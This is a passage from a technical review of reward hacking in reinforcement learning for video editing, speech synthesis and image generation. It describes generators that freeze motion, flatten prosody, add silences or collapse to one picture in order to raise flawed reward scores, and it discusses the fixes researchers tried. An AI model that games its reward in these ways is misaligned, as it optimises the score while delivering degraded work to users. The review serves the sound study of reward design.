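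The second method adjusted the random noise from which the editor generated a single clip, leaving the editor's weights unchanged. The first 40 steps matched the clip's appearance to a reference edit. Li and colleagues then capped the appearance terms for another 80 steps so that only the temporal term could raise the reward further, a deliberately harsh test of that term. Motion fell by 55 per cent, while CLIP-T, a measure of how well the clip matches the prompt, rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

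Fine-tuning is closest to ordinary training, although it uses DRaFT-1 here rather than GRPO. The editor generates a clip by removing noise in steps, and DRaFT-1 passes the gradient of the reward back through the last step into the editor's weights. The gradient shows which changes to the clip would raise the score, so DRaFT-1, unlike GRPO, can move the editor towards still clips that it has never sampled.

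The table shows how each reward changed motion and CLIP-T, including the motion-aware reward that Li and colleagues designed as a fix. The UniVideo columns cover only clips whose initial edits retained genuine motion.

| Reward during fine-tuning | UniVideo: motion | UniVideo: CLIP-T | CogVideoX-2b: motion | CogVideoX-2b: CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +0.05 | +19% | +0.02 |
| VideoScore | −21% | +0.01 | −42% | +0.01 |
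| RAFT flow | −35% | +0.05 | −88% | −0.01 |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | 0.00 | +9% | +0.02 |

Under the composite reward, UniVideo's edits matched the prompt better but lost 61 per cent of their motion. A developer watching only the reward and the prompt score would have seen both improve. The 61 per cent figure comes from a subset that leaves out clips with little motion to lose, and over all the UniVideo clips the drop was 28 per cent. The subset also seems to have been very small. Li and colleagues report that the motion-aware reward did better than the composite on every clip in it, with a p-value of 0.016 on a one-sided sign test. Six clips out of six would give that value, since (1/2)⁶ is about 0.016.

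The same composite increased motion by 19 per cent on CogVideoX-2b, which was tested with eight clips. Li and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the combination of reward and editor, but they do not identify what made the difference. A high capture rate is therefore a warning about what optimisation could exploit, not a prediction of what a given training run will do.

### Teaching the reward to register motion

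Li and colleagues started from their own reward model, trained on human ratings of about 7,700 edits, and first checked whether its internal features held enough information to detect lost motion. A linear classifier using those features could tell originals from frozen clips with 96.2 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy on hold-2 and hold-4 was only 52.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning the model on pairs of original and altered clips helped with frozen ones but left accuracy at 47 per cent on hold-2, so more examples of the same kind did not make up for features that barely captured the difference.

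They therefore gave the model an additional input, the change in each pixel between consecutive frames:

Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the frame at time t, and the tanh function compresses large changes. A repeated frame gives a difference of zero. The model is built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and receives these differences alongside the source and edited videos. Its training has three parts, the first of which teaches it to score the original edit above the hold-2, hold-4 and frozen versions.

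Every altered version in the first part of the training contains less change between frames than the original, so the rule "more change is better" would rank every pair correctly. An editor trained against such a reward could raise its score by shaking the picture. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this opposite shortcut in video generation, where pushing a motion reward too early or too hard can cause flicker and unstable camera shake. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore added fabricated motion in the second part of the training. They randomly shifted each frame of an original edit by up to 6 pixels and rotated it by up to 2 degrees, and trained the model to score the result below the original.

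The third part is an anchor that keeps the new model's scores on ordinary edits correlated with the old model's, so that learning about motion does not erase what the model had learned about quality. Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. The last column gives the rank correlation with human quality ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Rejects fabricated motion | Correlation with human ratings |
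|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Without fabricated motion | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues say that without fabricated motion the reward becomes a motion maximiser. The 53 per cent result supports a weaker claim, because a reward that simply favoured movement would choose the jittered clip nearly every time. This one chose it about half the time, which is still a weakness that training could exploit. The complete model handles jitter well but is less reliable with other kinds of false motion. When the alternative clip had coherent motion taken from an unrelated video, the model's choice matched the human majority's in 77 per cent of cases.

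The capture rate on the VE-Bench clips fell to 0 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 3.1 per cent. This may partly reflect the detection of duplicate frames, since every other frame-to-frame difference in a hold-2 clip is zero. Three alterations that were absent from training provide a stricter check. The model preferred the original in 91 per cent of cases when the middle of the clip was frozen, in every case when the clip contained short random freezes, and in 95 per cent of cases when the clip was slowed to a fifth of its speed, with each new frame blended from two real ones. The slowed clips contain no simple pattern of repeated frames, but blending leaves ghosting that the model may also detect.

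A simpler fix left the old reward model unchanged and added a separate term for how well the motion matched the source. This reduced the capture rate from 51 to 31 per cent. The added term could offset the old model's insensitivity to lost motion in some cases, but the rest of the score still came from features that barely changed when motion was lost.

Fine-tuning with the motion-aware reward kept motion near its starting level on both editors. On UniVideo, however, it did not improve CLIP-T, which the composite reward had raised by 0.05. The UniVideo results would look the same if fine-tuning had hardly changed the editor. The human study compared edits made before any of this fine-tuning, so the evidence that the motion-aware reward prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence that it produces better edits.

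### Static output in other video models

Text-to-video generators, which have no source clip to preserve, show the same tendency. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes training a video generator with GRPO. One of the rewards averaged scores across all frames from HPSv3, a model that scores individual images. This average cannot exceed the score of the best frame, and a clip that repeats that frame throughout reaches the limit. Training on HPSv3 alone led to static videos.

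Meituan's team added rewards for motion quality and for matching the text, normalised each within its group and took a weighted sum of the resulting advantages. The report's example pictures show movement returning, but the report does not measure the change. The team built its motion reward from VideoAlign, the project behind VideoReward. Li and colleagues found that VideoReward's motion-quality head preferred altered clips in 98 per cent of the cases they tested. Meituan's team had fine-tuned the model on its own labelled clips, in greyscale so that colour would not affect the scores, and this may have corrected the bias. The head may also judge naturally dull clips more accurately than artificially frozen ones.

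*Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the incentive for stillness instead of adding an incentive for motion. Its generator produces a video in sequence and is trained with an image reward. Scoring randomly chosen frames lowered the measured degree of motion by more than 10 percentage points. Scoring only the last frame preserved motion better, and the final model used that rule.

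Rewards trained on videos can fail as well. In *CoRe* (2026), a generator trained for 1,000 steps against a fixed reward model raised its reward score from 0.636 to 0.742. Its dynamic degree, a measure of how much its videos move, fell from 68.06 to 27.78, and its image quality fell slightly.

A more specific approach is to ask questions about what happens and when. Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* to train LingBot-Video, a video generator intended for robotics. They break each training caption into people and objects, what each one does, and when each action should happen. A vision-language model then answers questions about the frames from that interval. The reward is the weighted share of requirements that the video meets, with weights that depend on the complexity of the action.

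Suppose a caption describes a red cup on a table, which a hand lifts and then puts down. If the questions about the cup and the table each have a weight of 1 and those about the two actions each have a weight of 2, a still picture of the cup on the table scores 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. These weights are invented, but they show how the questions lower a static video's score without reducing it to zero. Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for the amount of motion, which a vision-language model rates from 1 to 5, and another that penalises unnatural slow motion. They compare the finished model with other systems, so their comparisons do not show how much any one reward reduced static output.

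For editing, such questions would also have to cover what happens in the source clip. The instruction to change a coat does not mention walking, so questions drawn from the instruction alone would omit it.

The answers need to be reliable too. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a generated video showed the correct way through a maze. The policy learned to make the figure move confidently along plausible but wrong paths. A program that measured how much of the path was correct gave a more stable training signal, but it required a known solution for each maze.

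## Speech synthesis: reading every sentence in the same tone

A text-to-speech model turns written text into spoken audio. It has to get the words right and also supply prosody, which is the melody, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech. "You're leaving" can be a statement or a question, depending on whether the pitch rises at the end.

Developers can automatically check whether synthesised speech contains the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program computes the character error rate, which is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number in the original text. For prosody, developers have no single correct reading to compare against, because a speaker can read most sentences well in many ways.

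*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn et al., 2025) describes a Korean text-to-speech model trained on a reward built from transcripts. The model made fewer errors but began to speak in a near-monotone. Users expect natural prosody without asking for it, just as they expect motion in an edited video.

### A reward made from transcripts

The policy was a one-billion-parameter model that generates speech tokens, which a decoder turns into sound. Shin and colleagues trained the model on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech and fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers. They then applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts.

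Their reward combined two measurements. The first was the character error rate, c. The second was the average negative log-likelihood per token, ℓ, which is low when the recogniser finds the transcription probable. Two formulas convert these into scores between 0 and 1, where the constants τ set how quickly each score falls:

accuracy score = 1 − tanh(τ₁ × c)

likelihood score = exp(−ℓ ÷ τ₂)

The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two:

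reward = 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ accuracy score + 0.4 ÷ likelihood score)

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so a reading that fails on either score gets almost no reward. This works much like gating, but it protects only the qualities in the formula.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lively reading and a flat one both have an accuracy score of 0.9 and a likelihood score of 0.8. Both earn a reward of 0.86, even though the flat one sounds duller. If the lively reading makes the recogniser slightly less certain, lowering its likelihood score to 0.7, its reward drops to 0.81. In a group of these two rollouts, GRPO would then give the flat reading an advantage of +1 and the lively one −1. Shin and colleagues did not test whether flat speech is easier to recognise. If it is, that would explain why training flattened the pitch even though the reward did not measure pitch.

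### What listeners preferred

The test set, KoCC-TTS, has 50 utterances from real call-centre conversations. In blind comparisons, 27 people listened to pairs of recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow, or declared a tie. Shin and colleagues converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a system rated d points above another is expected to win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

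| System | Character error rate | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Preference pairs, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| Preference pairs, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| Preference pairs, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |
| Supertone (commercial) | 2.98% | 1,047 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 4.74% | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts (commercial) | 2.91% | 849 |

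GRPO removed about seven wrong characters in every thousand, but the model fell from second place to last in listener preference. It had the lowest error rate of the nine models, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have picked it as the best. Its rating was 396 points below the base model's, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would prefer the base model about 91 per cent of the time. A plot of pitch values also shows a narrower range after GRPO.

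The paper gives no margins of error for the ratings. If the votes were spread evenly, each system appeared in about 130 of them, which is enough to trust a gap of 396 points but not one of 40.

### Speaker similarity and utterances that did not end

To counter the monotony, Shin and colleagues added a reward for sounding like the target speaker. A separate model converted the generated speech and the target speaker's voice into embeddings. The cosine similarity between them, rescaled from 0 to 1, had a weight of 0.2 in the harmonic mean. Similarity rose, but the error rate reached 42.63 per cent. The policy often read out the text and then failed to produce the token that ends a recording, so the recording continued past the end of the text.

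The new speaker-similarity term did not fill the gap it was meant to fill, because a person's voice remains recognisable in a monotone. It also seems to have opened another, since similarity can stay high however long the voice continues, and no other term directly requires the recording to stop. The accuracy term should have discouraged overlong recordings, because extra syllables that the recogniser transcribes count as insertions. Shin and colleagues describe both unstable training and partial reward hacking, but their results do not show how much each contributed.

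Listeners still rated this model 125 points higher than the one trained with plain GRPO. They were judging pitch and flow, and may have minded the monotone more than the errors.

Some later systems reward length and timing explicitly. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a GRPO reward that penalises unusually long or short recordings and favours plausible pauses and diversity among outputs. Other systems still leave prosody out. The reward in *SwanVoice* (2026) is the plain average of a pronunciation score and a speaker-similarity score.

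### Human preference pairs as a repair

Shin and colleagues' own remedy was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs that people have compared. For each pair, define the gap as the log-probability of the preferred recording minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (gap under the policy − gap under the reference model))

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the preferred recording more than the reference does. Nobody has to write a formula for prosody, because the listeners' choices already take it into account.

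In each of three rounds, the current model generated recordings, people judged 200 pairs, and DPO updated the model. Shin and colleagues conclude that this restores natural prosody with very little data, but their table supports a more modest conclusion. The first round started from the base model, so DPO never repaired the model whose prosody GRPO had flattened. The paper describes the first round's rating of 1,097 as a rise, but it is below the base model's 1,150. Only the second round beat the base model, by 40 points, which means winning about 56 per cent of comparisons. The third round fell below the base model again, and the models from all three rounds made more transcription errors than the base model.

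The experiment shows that training on 200 pairs at a time avoids the collapse, but it improves on no further training only slightly, if at all. It is still unknown whether the same pairs could fix a model that has already collapsed. A policy that speaks in a monotone would produce few lively recordings for listeners to prefer.

The choice of training method does not by itself protect prosody. In *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) examined models that other researchers had trained with DPO on pairs chosen for intelligibility. They converted repeated readings of the same sentence into sequences of speech tokens, then measured diversity by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. DPO reduced this diversity by about 19 per cent in CosyVoice 2 and about 3 per cent in MaskGCT. A model that repeated a single lively reading would also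 score low on this measure, so the loss is closer to the mode collapse seen in image generators than to flat delivery. The result still supports Shin and colleagues' view that the main problem is what the training signal measures.

### Rewards for emotion

One way to reward prosody automatically is to specify the emotion that the speech should convey and have a recogniser check for it. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained against such a recogniser that learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds like "p" and "t"), which raised the emotion score without making the speech more emotional. The reward did include a term for emotion here, but the policy exploited the recogniser's errors.

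Training passed the gradient of the reward directly back into the policy, which makes flaws in the recogniser easy to find. To make the recogniser more robust, Wang and colleagues softened its training labels so it would be less certain, mixed segments of different recordings so its scores would change gradually, and trained it on the small distortions that confused it most. Twenty Mandarin speakers then rated the results from 1 to 5.

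| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional speech | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Original emotion reward | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Hardened emotion reward | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The original reward had helped listeners hear the emotion but somewhat reduced naturalness, and the hardened reward improved both. The differences are small, and the confidence intervals for the two rewards overlap slightly. All the training speech came from one male speaker.

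Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *HPRO*, instead attribute the problem to using the same speech tokens for both words and emotion, because pushing for more emotion can then damage the words. They trained a model that splits the tokens into a content stream, checked by speech recognition, and a style stream, checked by measures of emotion. They then trained in stages, from short frames of sound to words to whole sentences. The word error rate fell from 5.42 to 4.02 per cent, and an automatic measure of emotional similarity rose from 0.641 to 0.672.

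Much of this improvement came before the sentence-level emotion reward was introduced. The first stage needs a real recording of each sentence and trains the policy to match its content and style. This is closer to imitation than to rewarding good prosody. Eighteen listeners rated the final model's emotion at 3.65 (SD 0.35) and CosyVoice 2's at 3.53 (SD 0.40), so any audible gain was slight.

A reward model trained on recordings can also reward the wrong thing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, had healthcare professionals record sentences as they would say them to older adults, and again in a neutral news style. They trained a reward model to prefer the first style and combined its score with a pronunciation score using a harmonic mean. The professionals spoke slowly, and the policy exaggerated this by inserting silences, increasing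 the total silence per recording from 5.4 to 11.5 seconds. The average rating from eight listeners aged 66 to 83 fell from 3.55 before reinforcement learning to 2.70 after it.

The fix was to retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs, ranked below the professionals' recordings, and to repeat this as the policy changed. After a further stage with new texts, silences returned to 5.4 seconds and the rating rose to 3.78. The retraining clearly undid the damage, but the gain over 3.55 is less certain because there were so few listeners.

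### Rewarding emphasis

Emphasis is easier to specify than emotion because the user can mark the words to stress. *EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that predicts from a recording which words sound emphasised. The reward was the balanced accuracy of the emphasis, plus speaker similarity, minus three times the word error rate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of marked words that were stressed and the share of unmarked words that were not. If one word in ten is marked, a completely flat reading scores 90 per cent on plain accuracy but only 50 per cent on balanced accuracy.

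GRPO trained only the component that chooses the length of the recording, while the speech model stayed fixed. This left the policy little room for shortcuts, but also limited what it could improve. On a second detector, not used in training, the resulting system had an F1 score of 0.75 for emphasis, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 for the fine-tuned speech model without the length component. Listeners preferred the GRPO-trained system in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 32.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. They clearly preferred the GRPO-trained system to a version whose length component had no reinforcement learning, by 43.7 to 30.0 per cent.

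### Scoring prosody without a target

A reward can check a reading against emotion labels or marked words, but most text has neither, so the reward must assess whether the reading suits the sentence. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) tried a fixed rule on a related problem, making Chinese text written by a language model sound less artificial. A speech synthesiser read each candidate text aloud, and the rule compared its pauses, speaking rate and pitch variation with human references. Choosing texts by this rule reduced their average distance to the references from 2.28 to 1.71.

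Human evaluation showed no preference for the better-scoring text, favouring it in 8 of 16 blind comparisons. A language-model judge that had passed a test on pairs with known answers favoured it in 9 of 16. Qian concludes that the rule measured the wrong thing, but 16 pairs are enough to detect only a very strong preference reliably. Qian calculates that detecting a 65 per cent preference would take about 100 pairs. The experiment selected among finished texts and did not train a speech model, so it raises doubts about the metric but does not demonstrate reward hacking.

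Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an automatic reward can work, in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*. They used DPO to train Qwen3-TTS, a model that copies a voice from a short sample, on expressive recordings from a stronger system. They then applied a group-based method similar to GRPO, with rewards for accuracy, sound quality, speaker similarity and prosody. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the prosody reward by judging how well the delivery suited the text. In a separate check, Gemini's choices matched people's on 80.1 per cent of pairs.

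Removing the prosody reward reproduced something like the collapse in Korean speech. DPO had raised the score of a speaker from the training set from 65.2 to 89.8 on a benchmark of emotional delivery. After the second stage, the score was 92.3 with the prosody reward but only 62.9 without it. If both tests used the same speaker, optimising only the other three qualities erased DPO's entire gain.

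That benchmark also relies on a model as judge, and listeners heard smaller changes. Their average rating for prosody rose from 3.45 to 3.80 with DPO, 3.90 with the second stage and 3.95 with a final stage. By the end, their rating for similarity to the original speaker had fallen from 4.00 to 3.80. The automatic reward thus seems to have been more important for keeping expressive prosody during reinforcement learning than for creating it.

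Other tests of such judges are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how much the prosody of two readings differed, and its answers correlated only weakly (0.27) with human ratings. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 860 utterances, many with deliberate errors, that linguists had labelled for ten aspects of speech. None of the four audio language models showed a significant positive correlation with the linguists on intonation under any prompt. The linguists agreed only moderately with each other on intonation, so part of the difficulty is in the task itself.

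Judging which of two readings suits a text better is probably easier than finding a particular error in one, which may explain why Hu and colleagues got better results. Bamgbose and colleagues also found that when they asked models for a separate mark on each aspect, the models often gave every recording the same mark. Under GRPO, a mark that never varies has no effect on the advantages, so listing intonation as a criterion in the rubric could have no effect on training.

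## Text-to-image generation: the same picture again and again

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written prompt, and most prompts leave nearly every detail open. "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute" does not specify the face, pose, lighting or camera angle, so thousands of different pictures would satisfy it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiverseGRPO* that after reinforcement learning, an image generator drew nearly the same expression from nearly the same viewpoint every time. This failure is called mode collapse. Each picture may be fine on its own, so the failure is visible only when a user asks for several alternatives and gets nearly identical pictures.

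### Why one kind of picture takes over

The pictures that suit a prompt fall into kinds, such as portraits from the front and portraits in profile. Let ref(x) be the probability that the starting model draws kind x, p(x) the probability that the trained policy draws it, and r(x) its reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ p(x) × r(x) − β × Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ ref(x))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one kind to another cannot change the total, because otherwise that move or its reverse would increase it. Adding probability to kind x changes the total at a rate of r(x) − β × log(p(x) ÷ ref(x)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every kind. Solving for p(x) gives

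p(x) = ref(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when two kinds a and b are compared, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do in their analysis of image generators:

p(a) ÷ p(b) = (ref(a) ÷ ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model draws two kinds of picture equally often, and the reward model scores one 1.0 and the other 0.9. With β at 0.02, the exponent is 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5, so the trained policy draws the first kind exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the second. That is 99.3 per cent of the time for the first kind and 0.7 per cent for the second. Most people would notice that the second kind had almost disappeared, even though they would hardly notice the difference in quality between the two.

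| β | Kind scored 1.0 | Kind scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.04 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows from the objective. Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when every picture is of the kind that scores 1.0 and none is of the kind that scores 0.9. In Liu and colleagues' model of how the policy gets there, each kind's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. From an even split the average is 0.95, so the 1.0 kind's share starts growing at 5 per cent per unit of time and the 0.9 kind's share starts shrinking at 5 per cent. The gap widens until only the best-scored kind is left. The argument also applies outside pictures, and a word that scores slightly higher can spread through a chatbot's answers in the same way.

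A reward can favour variety only if it scores several pictures together. When each picture is scored alone, the policy's expected reward is the average score of the pictures it generates, so ten copies of the best picture score at least as high as any ten different ones. If all faces score the same, the expected reward is the same whether the policy generates one face or a thousand.

### A bonus for rare pictures

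Liu and colleagues measured variety within each GRPO group. A program computes the visual distance between every pair of pictures with DreamSim, a model designed to match human judgements of similarity, and then sorts the pictures into clusters. In a group of N pictures, each member of a cluster of size n receives

reward = quality + 0.7 × √(N ÷ n)

If 15 of 16 pictures look alike, the square root is 1.03 for each of them and 4 for the other one. Once all the clusters are the same size, every picture gets the same bonus, which cancels in the group comparison, so only quality affects the result. However, the bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a botched picture that resembles none of the others also gets it.

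Liu and colleagues also changed the KL penalty. These generators remove noise in steps, with the early steps settling the overall structure and the later ones refining detail. Liu and colleagues attribute about 66 per cent of the change in diversity to the first third of the steps. The usual penalty adds up a KL term for every step, as *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes. Each term is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by the noise variance. That variance is largest at the start, so the penalty is weakest in the steps where it could do most to preserve variety. Liu and colleagues removed the division and penalised only the first four steps.

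They compared the result with Flow-GRPO, which *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* calls the first successful use of GRPO in image generation. The quality column below uses ImageReward, a preference model that was not used for the training rewards.

| Generator and training reward | Diversity: Flow-GRPO | Diversity: DiverseGRPO | Quality: Flow-GRPO | Quality: DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
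| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 1.365 | 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 1.350 | 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 1.304 | 1.324 |

DiverseGRPO's diversity scores were 14 to 19 per cent higher than Flow-GRPO's, and its quality scores were slightly better. But Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty slowed the gain in quality too much for a direct comparison, so the table does not show how much variety an ordinary penalty would have preserved. Changing the reward model from PickScore to HPSv3 also raised Flow-GRPO's diversity, by more than DiverseGRPO did under PickScore, although the two runs may not have moved equally far from the starting model. Diversity still fell during training with DiverseGRPO, but more slowly.

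### Dividing the reward by crowding

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) takes another approach, dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 rollouts reach outcome A, 4 reach outcome B and all score 1, each A rollout receives a reward of 1.33 and each B rollout receives 4. Both outcomes then receive 16 in total, so A no longer gains from being common. Sinha and colleagues show that the updates balance when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The kinds scored 1.0 and 0.9 would then have shares of 52.6 and 47.4 per cent, instead of 99.3 and 0.7.

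Two generated pictures are almost never identical, so counting repeats does not work for images. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of crowding. An image encoder turns each picture i into an embedding yᵢ, and the density around it is

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² ÷ 2h²)

where the sum runs over the whole group, including the picture itself. A near-duplicate adds almost 1 and a very different picture adds almost 0. The method divides each reward by ρ before GRPO computes the advantages. If three of four pictures are near-duplicates and all four score 1, the new rewards are about 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. The advantages are then −0.58 for each duplicate and +1.73 for the fourth picture, whereas plain GRPO would have given all four an advantage of zero.

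The width h sets how close pictures must be to count as near. A tiny h makes every picture look isolated, so nothing changes, while a huge h gives every picture the same density, so normalisation cancels the effect.

Shekhawat and colleagues first tested the method on a navigation task with four equally good destinations. Plain GRPO sent every run to one destination, while the density-scaled version sent between 23.6 and 25.8 per cent of runs to each. GRPO still earned a higher average reward, 6.96 against 4.59, because it stopped close to the reward peak at its one destination, so a developer who looked only at reward would have chosen the collapsed policy.

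In their text-to-image test, the policy was a small language model trained to rewrite the user's prompt, and an unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew one picture from each rewrite. One reward depended only on alignment. It was 1 if the picture's CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeded 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The other reward multiplied alignment by an aesthetic factor and kept the same threshold. The table gives results on COCO prompts with Qwen3-0.6B as the policy. The Vendi score is roughly the effective number of different items in a set.

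| Method | Different pictures (Vendi) | Different rewrites (Vendi) | CLIP alignment | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, random seeds | 8.60 | – | 0.27 | 21.53 |
| CADS, no training | 12.93 | – | 0.26 | 20.86 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 8.76 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 20.92 |
| Density scaling, combined reward | 13.04 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 20.80 |
| GRPO, alignment reward | 9.47 | 1.59 | 0.26 | 21.24 |
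| Density scaling, alignment reward | 20.13 | 2.43 | 0.22 | 20.34 |

With the combined reward, GRPO reduced the prompt rewrites to effectively one. The pictures remained as varied as those from the original prompt because the image generator's random seeds still differed. Density scaling made both the rewrites and the pictures more varied. However, CADS, which varies the prompt's influence while the picture forms, produced almost as many different pictures as density scaling, with better alignment and no training.

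The alignment reward produced the most variety and the largest loss of fidelity. Average CLIP alignment fell from 0.26 to 0.22, close to the threshold of 0.2, though Shekhawat and colleagues report no significant loss. Alignment fell because every picture above the threshold got the same reward, so training that favoured variety encouraged the policy to spread over everything that barely qualified. The same gap in the reward had done little harm under GRPO.

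Reward-proportional sampling also depends on bad pictures scoring close to zero. If ten mediocre kinds of picture scored 0.5 each alongside the two good ones, the mediocre kinds would make up 5 ÷ 6.9, or 72 per cent, of the output. The threshold gives badly mismatched pictures a reward of zero, but it has to be high enough to exclude mediocre ones as well.

### Lurid colours and extra limbs

Image rewards leave out more than variety. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several common rewards and examined how each affected the pictures.

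Training with HPS, a model of human preferences, as the reward led to vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. The run's evaluation scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are present, led to plain scenes with the objects in the centre. So did ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Both rewards made the pictures less varied and less realistic, much as rewarding prompt-following alone had produced black silhouettes in the FIRM project. Combining HPS with the detector reduced these effects, but the colours were still too strong.

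All four set-ups also produced structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a clean picture with a faulty one. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. The detector's ties mostly reflect a gap in the reward rather than a judge error, since a racket with a bent frame is still recognisably a racket. When a clean picture and a faulty one get the same score, GRPO does not push the model away from the fault.

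In their repair, ArtifactReward, a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability that it answers "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A language model refined the question by examining pictures the current version misjudged, proposing revisions and keeping those that worked best on about 200 labelled pictures. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate surrealism. This criterion was based on failures that had already appeared, unlike a pitfall criterion written before training.

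ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. That figure may overstate its accuracy if the pairs overlap with the pictures used to tune the question. Hong and colleagues also added ArtifactReward to the training rewards, which is a better test. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores on the WISE benchmark for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

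| Reward during training | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but with HPS on the larger model it lowered the aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour.

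The table also shows that only some of the reported reward hacking meets the stricter definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires realism to fall below its starting value. This happened only when the larger model was trained with HPS or the detector. Every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic than before, despite their visible faults, because the model had started so low that even a poor reward could improve it.

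### Legible text and worse pictures

A correctness reward can cause the same damage even when it accurately measures what it checks. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested words inside pictures, such as a name on a shop front. The reward was the accuracy of the text as read by a character-recognition program. In 600 steps, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts. The reward depended only on the text, so it did not penalise flaws in the rest of the picture.

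The standard KL penalty protects the rest of the picture, but it applies to every rollout and slows progress on the text. He and colleagues argue that only rollouts with misleadingly high rewards need it. They identify these by comparing the training reward with two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor:

uncertainty = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other two

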